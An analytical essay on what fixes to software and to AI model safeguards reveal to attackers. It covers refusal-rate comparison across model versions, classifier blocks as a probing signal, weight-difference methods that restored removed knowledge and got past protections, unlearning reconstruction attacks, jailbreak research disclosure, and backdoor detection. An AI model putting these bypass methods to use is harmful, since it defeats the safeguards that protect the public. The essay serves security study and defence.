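Organisations delay updates partly because updates sometimes break things. Microsoft stopped offering one Windows update it had released on 26 March 2026 and published another five days later (Microsoft's *The April 2026 Windows security update is now available* (2026)). Hotpatches have also had problems, including a fault that affected only devices receiving them through Autopatch (Microsoft's *March 10, 2026—Hotpatch KB5079420* (2026)).

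Whether it is worth waiting depends on a comparison. Let f be the chance that an update seriously breaks a machine in a way that a delay of d days would have revealed, and B the cost of that damage. Let r be the daily chance that an attacker breaks into an unpatched machine through the flaw, and C the cost of the break-in. Waiting is better only if

fB > rdC

If one update in a thousand does serious damage, a break-in does 50 times as much harm, and the delay is a week, then r has to be below about 1 in 350,000 per day for waiting to be worthwhile. When most exploits took a month to write, r was close to zero in the first week, so waiting added little risk. For many flaws r may still be below the threshold, since attackers never use most of them, but administrators can't tell in advance which ones.

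The formula treats each machine separately, but one bad update can disable a whole hospital at once, so it is sensible to install updates on a small group first. Windows Autopatch does this, and lets administrators pause or undo an update if devices start failing (Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates*). Because exploits arrive in hours, the first group may need to run the update for a day instead of a week. Microsoft also publishes optional previews of the non-security changes two weeks before each monthly update, according to *Microsoft evolving Windows 11 vulnerability management*, so customers can find many compatibility problems before the security fixes arrive.

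Frequent releases tire the people who support them. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) reports that support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a release. On a four-week cycle, the volunteers who answer these questions had 18 quieter days before the next release. They now have four, and Mozilla acknowledges that burnout is a real risk.

### Protecting machines that still have the flaw

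Faster releases do little to protect factory controllers, medical devices and other equipment that owners can't update quickly. Xiao and colleagues expect such devices to become more exposed as exploits get easier to make. Where patching is too slow, myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) recommends containment, which usually means cutting a device off from every part of the network it doesn't need. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a program, someone may be able to apply a newer fix to the old version as a *micropatch*. Malone, Wang and colleagues investigate this approach in *Applicable Micropatches and Where to Find Them* (2021).

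Defenders can also block dangerous inputs before they reach the device. A patch can help them do this as much as it helps attackers, because the condition an input must meet to exploit the flaw also identifies which inputs to block. Brumley and colleagues point out that researchers had already used similar formulas to generate such filters. In their simplified Internet Explorer example, exactly three inputs cause an overflow. A filter that recognises only one known exploit, such as 4,294,967,294, lets the other two through. A filter based on the flaw itself rejects any input that would fail the patch's new check, so it blocks all three.

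Real filters are rarely this exact. A filter has to interpret input the same way as the program behind it, and attackers look for differences. Backslashes, for example, got past Microsoft's ASP.NET filter. A filter also can't inspect encrypted traffic unless something decrypts it first, and one that is too broad will block legitimate users.

A security company that sends customers a readable filter before Patch Tuesday has in effect published part of the patch, because anyone who can read the filter learns roughly what the flaw is. The React team avoided much of this problem by working with hosting companies, which could put defences on their own servers without giving anyone a copy. That works well for websites, but a hospital's scanner needs a filter on the hospital's network, which means giving the hospital a copy.

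### Attacking the fix before release

Vendors can use attackers' methods to test their own patches before release. A vendor already has the old program, the new one and usually a proof of concept, so it can ask an agent to find a variation of the attack that still works against the new version. Such a test would probably have caught the one-character change that defeated Microsoft's first SharePoint patch.

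Having an agent try to bypass each fix would be fairly cheap for a large company. Mythos Preview's Windows crashes cost about $120 each, and at that price one attempt on each of the 1,093 flaws in the November 2026 release would cost about $131,000. The real cost could be higher, because bypassing a good fix may be harder than triggering the original flaw. A failed attempt also wouldn't prove the fix complete. Even Mythos Preview triggered some of the Firefox flaws on only some attempts, so a vendor would have to run the agent many times before its failures were strong evidence that a fix worked.

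Google has automated part of this work for Chrome. One agent writes several possible fixes, a second criticises them, and others write tests for each kind of device. Rafa (2026) reports in *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security* that two versions of Chrome contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. This count measures speed and doesn't show how many of the fixes were complete. Developers still review the results, which takes more work as the number of fixes grows.

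### Removing whole classes of flaws

A longer-term approach is to write software with fewer flaws to patch. Many of the flaws in the earlier examples let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. In a *memory-safe language* such as Rust, the compiler and built-in checks prevent this in ordinary code. If FreeType's image code had been written in such a language, an oversized image would probably have stopped the program instead of overwriting its memory. Google is using Rust to replace the parts of Chrome with the worst security record, including those that decode images and fonts.

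Most of Chrome is still in C++, which lacks these protections, and rewriting it will take years. In the meantime, Google is making the existing code safer. C++ code often passes the address of some data separately from its length, and a programmer can easily forget to compare them. Google is replacing these pairs with a type that keeps them together, and 97% of the code by Chrome's own developers now compiles without warnings about this kind of mistake. Google also plans to check the arithmetic that determines how much memory to set aside, which would stop overflows like the one in Brumley's example. However, Chrome also ships about 1,700 components by outside developers, and Google is still extending the work to some of the most important ones.

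Other defences leave the flaw in place but make it harder to use it to take control. Xiao and colleagues recommend two. When a program calculates a jump's destination as it runs, Control Flow Guard checks that the destination is permitted. A *hardware shadow stack* keeps a protected second copy of each return address and stops the program if the copies differ. Defences like these apply to the step from a crash to a working exploit, where the language models differed most. But Mythos Preview got past Windows' kernel defences eight times, so they are a reason to expect fewer exploits rather than none. Google expects such runtime protections to bring smaller and smaller gains within a few years, because each new check slows the program.

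Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. OCaml is memory-safe, but Madhavapeddy's cohttp library still had a path traversal flaw. SharePoint's login exception was also a logic mistake, as are the missing permission checks that exploit_agent was looking for.

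## What changes to an AI model's safeguards reveal

When a developer repairs an AI model's safeguards, the change might show an attacker an input that got past the old safeguard or one that still gets past the new one. A software patch mainly reveals how to attack the old version, and that knowledge stays useful until people install the patch. A fix to a hosted model usually takes effect for every customer at once, so an attacker who learns the old jailbreak from the fix is too late to use it.

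Old versions of a model still exist as snapshots and, if the model is open-weight, as downloaded copies that the developer can't recall. Another developer's model may have the same weakness, in which case a fix to one model hints at the weakness in the other.

Even a fix to a hosted service can take time to reach everyone. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company changed Fable 5's biology classifier in its own products on 6 August 2026, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. This delay is a patch gap, though only a few companies have to act to close it. The gap helps attackers only if the change made the classifier stricter, but Anthropic was then trying to reduce false alarms.

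An input that still gets past a model's safeguards after a fix is more useful to an attacker because it works against everyone. Finding one is like bypassing an incomplete software patch, as attackers did with SharePoint in July 2025.

How hard this is depends on what an outsider can compare and where they can test their guesses. (A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds.)

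| | Software patch | Change to a hosted model | Change to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can compare | Old and new files | Answers, while both versions are available | Old and new weights |
| Who still has the old version | Anyone who hasn't updated | Customers using an older snapshot | Anyone who kept a copy |
| Where an attacker can test inputs | On a private copy | On the developer's servers | On a private copy |

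An attacker can fail on a private copy without alerting anyone, but every attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where staff or software may notice it. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy has "real costs" in the company's dealings with customers.

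### Comparing refusals

The simplest way to look for a change is to send the same requests to both versions and count the refusals. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The observer therefore has to ask repeatedly. The number of times to ask each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the observer an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size (80% power).

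An observer needs about 7 samples per version to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 80%, and about 1,090 to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. The approximation is rough for samples as small as 7, and another common form of the formula gives about 10, but large changes clearly take few samples to detect.

Searching 1,000 requests for large changes, with seven queries per request on both versions, would take 14,000 queries, which a serious attacker could afford. About 50 unchanged requests would look different by chance, but the observer could remove most of these by testing them again.

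But the observer has to write the 1,000 requests first. BinDiff points an analyst to the changed functions in a file the analyst has never read, while an observer of a hosted model has no similar guide. Suppose a developer blocks a particular way of disguising requests for dangerous information. If the observer asks plainly, both the old and new versions will refuse, and the observer will see no change. Noticing the fix requires using the disguise, so the observer must already have the jailbreak or something close to it.

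### What changed in ChatGPT

In 2023, OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same 100 sensitive questions to all four snapshots and labelled the responses by hand. They then repeated the test using a popular public jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of questions that each snapshot answered directly.

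| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | With jailbreak, March | With jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much more resistant to the jailbreak, but the new version still answered 31 of the 100 questions, compared with 78 for the March snapshot. The new GPT-3.5 answered 96. An attacker could have taken advantage of this by trying the old jailbreak again, without comparing the versions, and the March snapshot was still available.

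The formula above gives about 66 questions to detect GPT-4's change from 21% to 5%, so 100 were enough. Detecting GPT-3.5's change from 2% to 8% takes about 200, so its greater willingness to answer plain questions may have been partly chance.

An observer also can't assume that a change in refusals was a safety fix, because a developer can accidentally change how often a model refuses while training it for something else. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend. Over the same period, the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

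GPT-4 also gave fewer reasons for its refusals. In March, it might give a paragraph explaining why it refused a question, but in June it gave a one-sentence apology. Short refusals annoy people with legitimate questions, but they give attackers less information to use.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed refusals over a longer period than earlier work. It tracked five models and found that the refusal rates of four changed over time. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models, but it had not announced the smaller changes on individual topics. The researchers found unannounced changes in how models handled questions about Israel and about medical abortion. They knew which topics to watch, and an attacker would need to know this too in order to find such changes.

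Some of these measurements may be less precise than they look. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of changing models, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and notes that none states the smallest change it could detect. In one of these studies, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

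### Detecting that something changed

Detecting that a model has changed costs much less than finding out how it changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They requested a single token each time and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its possible choices. They found 37 suspected changes, at an estimated cost of 14 cents per model per year, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two older methods.

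Some developers don't show customers these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by using *border inputs*, on which a model is nearly undecided between two answers. Even a tiny change to the model can make one answer much more common. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that relies only on a model's answers.

Neither method can distinguish a new safeguard from a cheaper way of running the same model. Two of the companies contacted about suspected changes for the 2025 study replied that they couldn't share details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose hosts may have altered them for reasons unrelated to safety.

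An attacker could still use such a method as an alarm, running the larger refusal test only when the model changed. Programs that watch public code for security fixes would work similarly. But researchers ran these tests, and none of the studies describes an attacker comparing two versions of a model to get past a safeguard. An attacker with a working jailbreak can keep trying it, and one without a jailbreak would learn little from an alarm.

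### Blocks that users can see

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes new classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

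A notice like this is useful to an attacker. An ordinary refusal may not reveal whether a classifier intervened, the main model was being cautious, or it misunderstood. A visible switch away from the main model shows that a classifier blocked the request, so the attacker can change one detail and try again. Each attempt gives only a yes or no, and 20 such answers could distinguish about a million possibilities if each one halved those remaining. Real requests don't divide so evenly, so an attacker would need many more attempts.

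Blocks by Anthropic's classifiers are also an imprecise signal. The classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave what the company calls a safety margin, so someone who finds the limit of what they allow still doesn't know which blocked requests are dangerous. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a block may have nothing to do with what the user typed.

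Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to requests about biology, copying the model and some kinds of AI development, where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity requests that a classifier blocks before the model starts answering. The charge is too small to deter a determined attacker. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 14,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $140. The greater risk to the attacker is probably that Anthropic would notice so many blocked requests.

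A developer could reveal less by hiding the block. Anthropic tried this with requests about AI research, but Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic withdrew the policy a day after the launch and now lists AI development among the areas with visible blocks.

Attackers learn less from a safeguard that covertly limits a model's answers, but so do honest users. A security researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or a safeguard has limited it, and may rely on that answer. Vague software advisories cause a similar problem for administrators, who at least know that a patch exists.

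### What model updates reveal about training data

Privacy research provides the clearest evidence that comparing two versions of a model can reveal more than examining one. When developers update a model with new data or remove somebody's data from it, the difference between the versions can expose that data.

In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues studied small models that sort images or places into categories. They updated a model with one new example, sent the same 100 inputs to the old and new versions, and subtracted one set of output probabilities from the other. A second model, trained on 10,000 practice updates, used the differences to guess the new example's category. On a set of colour photographs in ten categories, it was right 96% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

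The attack became much less accurate as the update grew. With 100 new photographs, the second model identified the most common category only 29% of the time. The attack also needed the full list of probabilities, which chatbot users don't see.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, extended the idea to models that generate text. They gave each possible phrase a score:

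score = Σ [probability of the next token in the new model − probability in the old model]

The sum is over the tokens in the phrase. A phrase scores highly if the update made its words much more likely in that order, even if the phrase is improbable under both models.

In one test, researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with another 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about the Middle East. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. A comparison of the two models ranked it second among phrases starting with "Turkey". A search using only the updated model didn't find it in the first 10,000 results.

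Adding more harmless data to the update didn't reliably prevent the leak. *Differential privacy*, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, reduced it but took more computation and made the model less useful. Showing users only the few most likely next words worked well without harming the model. Hiding probabilities altogether should protect even more, although developers often do this for other reasons.

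### Removing data can expose it

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance because somebody has asked a company to delete their records. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that this can expose the very record it removes. For linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, they derived

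C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

β⁺ and β⁻ are the model's parameters before and after the deletion, and x is the deleted record. C is a table showing how the features in the data vary together, which an attacker can estimate from similar public data. The term α is a single unknown number.

Suppose the data records 100 people's ages, in years above or below the average, plus a constant that is always 1. If the squares of these age differences add up to 2,500, C multiplies the change in the age parameter by 2,500 and the change in the constant's parameter by 100. If those changes were 0.004 and 0.01, the results are 10 and 1. The 1 matches the constant's known value, so the 10 means the deleted person was ten years older than average.

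An attacker who has a simple model's weights from before and after a record is deleted can recover that record almost exactly, even if the developer deletes the data perfectly and retrains the model from scratch. This is close to patch diffing, because the repair itself shows what was sensitive. Language models, however, are vastly more complicated than the model in this attack.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a similar leak in two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2. They retrained the models without certain passages, then tried to recover the second half of each passage from its first half. Their method favours words to which the original model assigns a higher probability than the retrained one does. The table gives the share of passages they recovered exactly from two test datasets, MUSE and WMDP (which covers hazardous knowledge).

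| Model and data | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, WMDP | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2, WMDP | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The deletion worked well against someone who had only the new version. Access to both versions more than doubled the recovery rate for Phi-1.5, but it helped much less with Llama 2 on the MUSE data, where the old version alone already revealed much.

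An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to both versions at once. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could save the old model's probabilities and compare them with the new model's after the update. Many hosted models don't reveal these probabilities, so the danger is greatest with open-weight models.

Faster unlearning methods adjust an existing model instead of retraining it, and can leave behind some of the information they were meant to remove. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after unlearning. A simple test could still detect information about the supposedly forgotten data, and models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks.

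An attempt to remove information from an AI model resembles an incomplete software fix if the model no longer gives the information readily but still contains it. Refusal training is weaker in this respect, since it usually doesn't try to remove the information. It teaches the model when to withhold the information, and a jailbreak gets around that training.

### Comparing the insides of open models

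Someone with the weights of both versions can look for a change without guessing which requests to send. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

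Researchers compared 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice, with their original versions. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both versions of each model. They then took the difference between the two versions' activations over the first five tokens, averaged the results, and translated the average into words. The baking model produced words such as "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking.

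They then asked a language-model agent to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for. With the activation differences and five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The agent with the activation differences also got the specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

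A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model only on examples of one jailbreak might leave traces in the model that show what it was trying to block. Minder and colleagues didn't test this, and broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a general chatbot, left little or no trace. Developers can also hide a narrow change by mixing in unrelated examples. Adding one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents averaged no more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying the general topic.

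Mixing other data into a model's training can hide a safeguard fix, much as large Windows updates hide repairs among other changes. Current language models can still find many of the repairs in those updates. Mixing in data may work better because it changes the weights themselves, while a Windows update leaves the repair recognisable. However, it can also make the training less effective. When very little other data was added, one small Llama model trained on false facts lost nearly all trace of them, but it also learned them less well. A developer who hides a safeguard fix this way could therefore end up with a weaker safeguard.

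Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, worked from the weights alone. They subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

They then used a standard mathematical method to break ΔW down into separate directions of change, ordered by size. The largest directions often corresponded to behaviour that the fine-tuning had added. By watching for inputs that produced unusual activity along these directions, they detected between 36% and 95% of questions about topics that a model had supposedly unlearned, depending on the model, with few false alarms.

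The same directions could weaken a safeguard. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to restore some of the dangerous knowledge removed from one model. They also got past the protection in 82% of tests on another model, which had been trained to stop harmful answers. This is perhaps the closest published equivalent to building an exploit from a patch, because the change revealed which part of the model the safeguard depended on.

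An attacker with both versions may not need to compare their weights. If the old version lacks the safeguard, the attacker can just use that version, much as someone who owns an unpatched program doesn't need an exploit to run it. Comparing the weights is more useful when the new version is better in other ways and the attacker wants those improvements without the safeguard.

Defenders also have reason to make these comparisons. A person who shares a modified open model may have planted a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a secret word or phrase switches on. Ordinary tests may never reveal the behaviour to someone who doesn't know the phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) brings together several ways of turning the changes into a ranked list of words that an auditor can read, and tests them on backdoors designed to evade particular methods. Zhong and Raghunathan's method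 caught at least 93% of attempts to use the backdoors they tested, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

### How far a fix reaches

Whether an attacker can still get past a new safeguard depends largely on how well it blocks attacks its developer hasn't seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. A classifier checked each request before the main model received it.

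The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. A language model then generated up to 1,000 variations of each example, and the strongest defence used these to retrain the classifier. The researchers tested the classifier on new attacks of the same kinds and on modified attacks that weren't in its training data, such as requests disguised with a different code.

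Retraining reduced the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% and of the modified ones by 93.6%. If 1,000 attacks of each type had succeeded before, about 4 of the familiar ones and 64 of the modified ones would still succeed. The fix also worked against most attacks that differed from the retraining examples, but an attacker who changed the method slightly was about 16 times as likely to succeed as one who didn't.

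Without the variations, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another defence, which searched requests for patterns of text that resembled the examples, also stopped most familiar attacks but did noticeably worse on the modified ones. Microsoft's first SharePoint patch failed for a similar reason, since it looked for one exact ending to a web address.

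Peng and colleagues also checked whether the defences blocked innocent requests. The retrained classifier only slightly increased refusals on real users' conversations, but the researchers had included conversations from the same collection in its training data, so the increase might be larger for unfamiliar requests.

However, the researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, while a real attacker can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to get around it. They also assume that the developer will notice a successful jailbreak and that one success won't do catastrophic harm. The second assumption is more plausible for spam than for help with a biological weapon.

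Fable 5 provides some evidence from a much newer system. One outside tester sent it harmful cybersecurity requests using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of the requests. Outside researchers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing it without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

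Those results didn't rule out narrower jailbreaks. Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign access to the model because of their findings. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier and brought the model back on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

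The suspension meant that nobody could use the reported technique on the old safeguards while Anthropic prepared the fix. Software companies usually can't prevent attacks this way. Microsoft, for example, couldn't switch off every unpatched copy of Windows for two and a half weeks. But taking a model offline disrupts its customers' work, and Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify the suspension. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

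The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, an attacker would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. The actual chance of getting useful help should be lower, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. Someone making 100 attempts would also leave an obvious record on the company's servers.

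The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is comparable to Peng and colleagues' 99.6% for familiar attacks. A figure for modified versions of the technique would be a much better guide to whether an attacker could learn from the fix, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anyone who had saved harmless requests from June could resend them in July and see roughly where the safeguards had become stricter, but they still wouldn't know what the classifier missed. A narrower fix would bother fewer programmers, but it could show more precisely what Anthropic was trying to stop and block fewer similar attacks.

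## What published jailbreak research gives attackers and defenders

An attacker can usually learn more from a paper about a jailbreak than from the fix for it. When Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, outsiders could see that the model had begun refusing more requests, but not how the technique worked. Someone with a written description of the technique could have started developing variations the same day.

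### What a fix leaves useful

Some jailbreak researchers publish a prompt that works. Others describe only the type of weakness, or announce that they have found one without giving details. Blocking the published prompt makes only some of this information useless.

| What researchers publish | Its use to an attacker once the developer has blocked the published prompt |
|---|---|
| The prompt itself | Little on that model, but it may still work on older snapshots or other companies' models |
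| The news that a jailbreak exists | A reason to keep looking |
| The type of weakness | A place to start, until the developer has dealt with the whole type |
| A method for producing new prompts | A lot, because the attacker can generate prompts until one works |
| The design of a safeguard | A lot, if the attacker can build a copy to practise on |

Peng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much more useful a method is to an attacker than a single prompt. Their retrained classifier let through 0.4% of the familiar attacks that had worked before and 6.4% of the modified ones. At those rates, an attacker who makes 35 independent attempts has a 13% chance of at least one success with familiar prompts and a 90% chance with modified ones. The 90% is probably too high, because similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. But only an attacker who has a method, rather than just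 a copied prompt, can keep producing modified prompts.

A jailbreak method can also work on models released after its publication. The security company NeuralTrust described a method called Echo Chamber on 23 June 2025, and the AI company xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July. Within two days, a combination of Echo Chamber and an older method had jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025).

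For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers sorted existing jailbreak prompts, compared how well different strategies worked, and studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote their own. They used what they learned to build a prototype that writes jailbreaks automatically.

Details of a defence can help attackers too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector to catch them. When the researchers discarded every article the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

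### Which side learns more

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. Swire uses these cases to try to explain when computer security experts are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
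|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

An army keeps the map of its minefield secret because it would gain almost nothing by publishing it. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect others to find and fix its mistakes. Jailbreak research often falls into a third category, information sharing, which is the most awkward case because attackers and defenders can both use what is published.

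Swire thought secrecy worked best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but the others will walk round it and may tell their friends where it is. Computer systems usually face repeated, low-effort attacks by people who share what they learn, so a hidden trap soon stops working. The owner can fill in the old pits and dig new ones elsewhere, or use hidden cameras, which an intruder can walk past many times without discovering.

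The developer of a hosted model can change a classifier between attacks and can search its records afterwards for suspicious accounts without showing attackers what it looks for. The developer of a downloadable model can't do either once people have their own copies.

Swire argued about almost this distinction with Dave Aitel, the exploit developer who later ridiculed automatic exploit generation. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) preserves their exchange. Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, so one copy is enough to learn its secrets. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's computer if the attacker doesn't have continuous access to it. Aitel's point applies to open-weight models and Swire's to hosted ones, though a hosted model's customers still get many attempts.

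In the 2004 article, Swire concludes that secrecy suits defenders who can recognise one another and have someone in charge who can put a defence in place. Disclosure is more useful when protection depends on many outsiders whom nobody can reach privately. By this test, a hosted model is closer to an army than to open-source software, because one company can change it for everyone and a researcher can report the problem to that company alone. The people running a downloadable model are scattered, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them, even though attackers will read it too.

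The theory is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take "weeks to figure out". Software vendors could make the same mistake about patches.

### Where the software comparison breaks down

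OpenAI borrowed an idea from software security in February 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news, and called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

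Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were relying too heavily on such comparisons. They argue that publication helps an attacker who is skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to a given attacker is roughly

gain = (chance of being able to use the published information) − (chance of finding it anyway)

The table uses invented figures to show how the gain depends on what researchers publish.

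| Attacker | Finds the jailbreak anyway | Can use a general description | Can use a working prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Skilled amateur | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| Expert | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A general description raises the skilled amateur's chances by 60 percentage points and the other two attackers' by only 5 each. A working prompt raises the novice's chances by 95 points. Withholding the prompt therefore does most to stop the least skilled attackers, who are probably the most numerous. That protection will shrink if a novice can give the description to an AI agent and get a working prompt back.

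Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject researchers' common argument that publishing does little harm because another group would soon publish the same thing, since every group could use that excuse.

Published research helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe software patches as quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. That is too generous, because many patches are incomplete and organisations install them slowly. Even so, other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only fully effective remedy was to get rid of the master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

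Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly worried about people using AI to deceive other people. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself, so the developer has a better chance of fixing it.

Even with a hosted model, the developer can seldom be sure that a fix is complete. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that software flaws are easier to find and patch. An open-weight model is more like the master-key system, because copies of the old version stay in use.

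Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They considered only security, deliberately leaving out other benefits of open research such as faster science and better public oversight of laboratories.

### Whether attackers would find it anyway

Supporters of openness often assume that attackers already know about the flaws, or soon will. Swire compared this assumption to the theory that share prices already reflect everything there is to know about a company. Shostack + Friends Blog explains that supporters of open source had implicitly assumed the strongest version of the theory, in which disclosure can't help attackers because it tells them nothing new.

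Professional testers keep finding jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for most of the leading developers, reports a 100% success rate against those models. In July 2026, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

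However, Davies also says that developers' safeguards have made attacks significantly harder. The outside researchers who tested Fable 5 in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak. Better safeguards make it more dangerous to publish the attacks that still work. If only a few expert teams can break a hosted model, most attackers wouldn't find the jailbreak themselves, so publishing it would help them a great deal.

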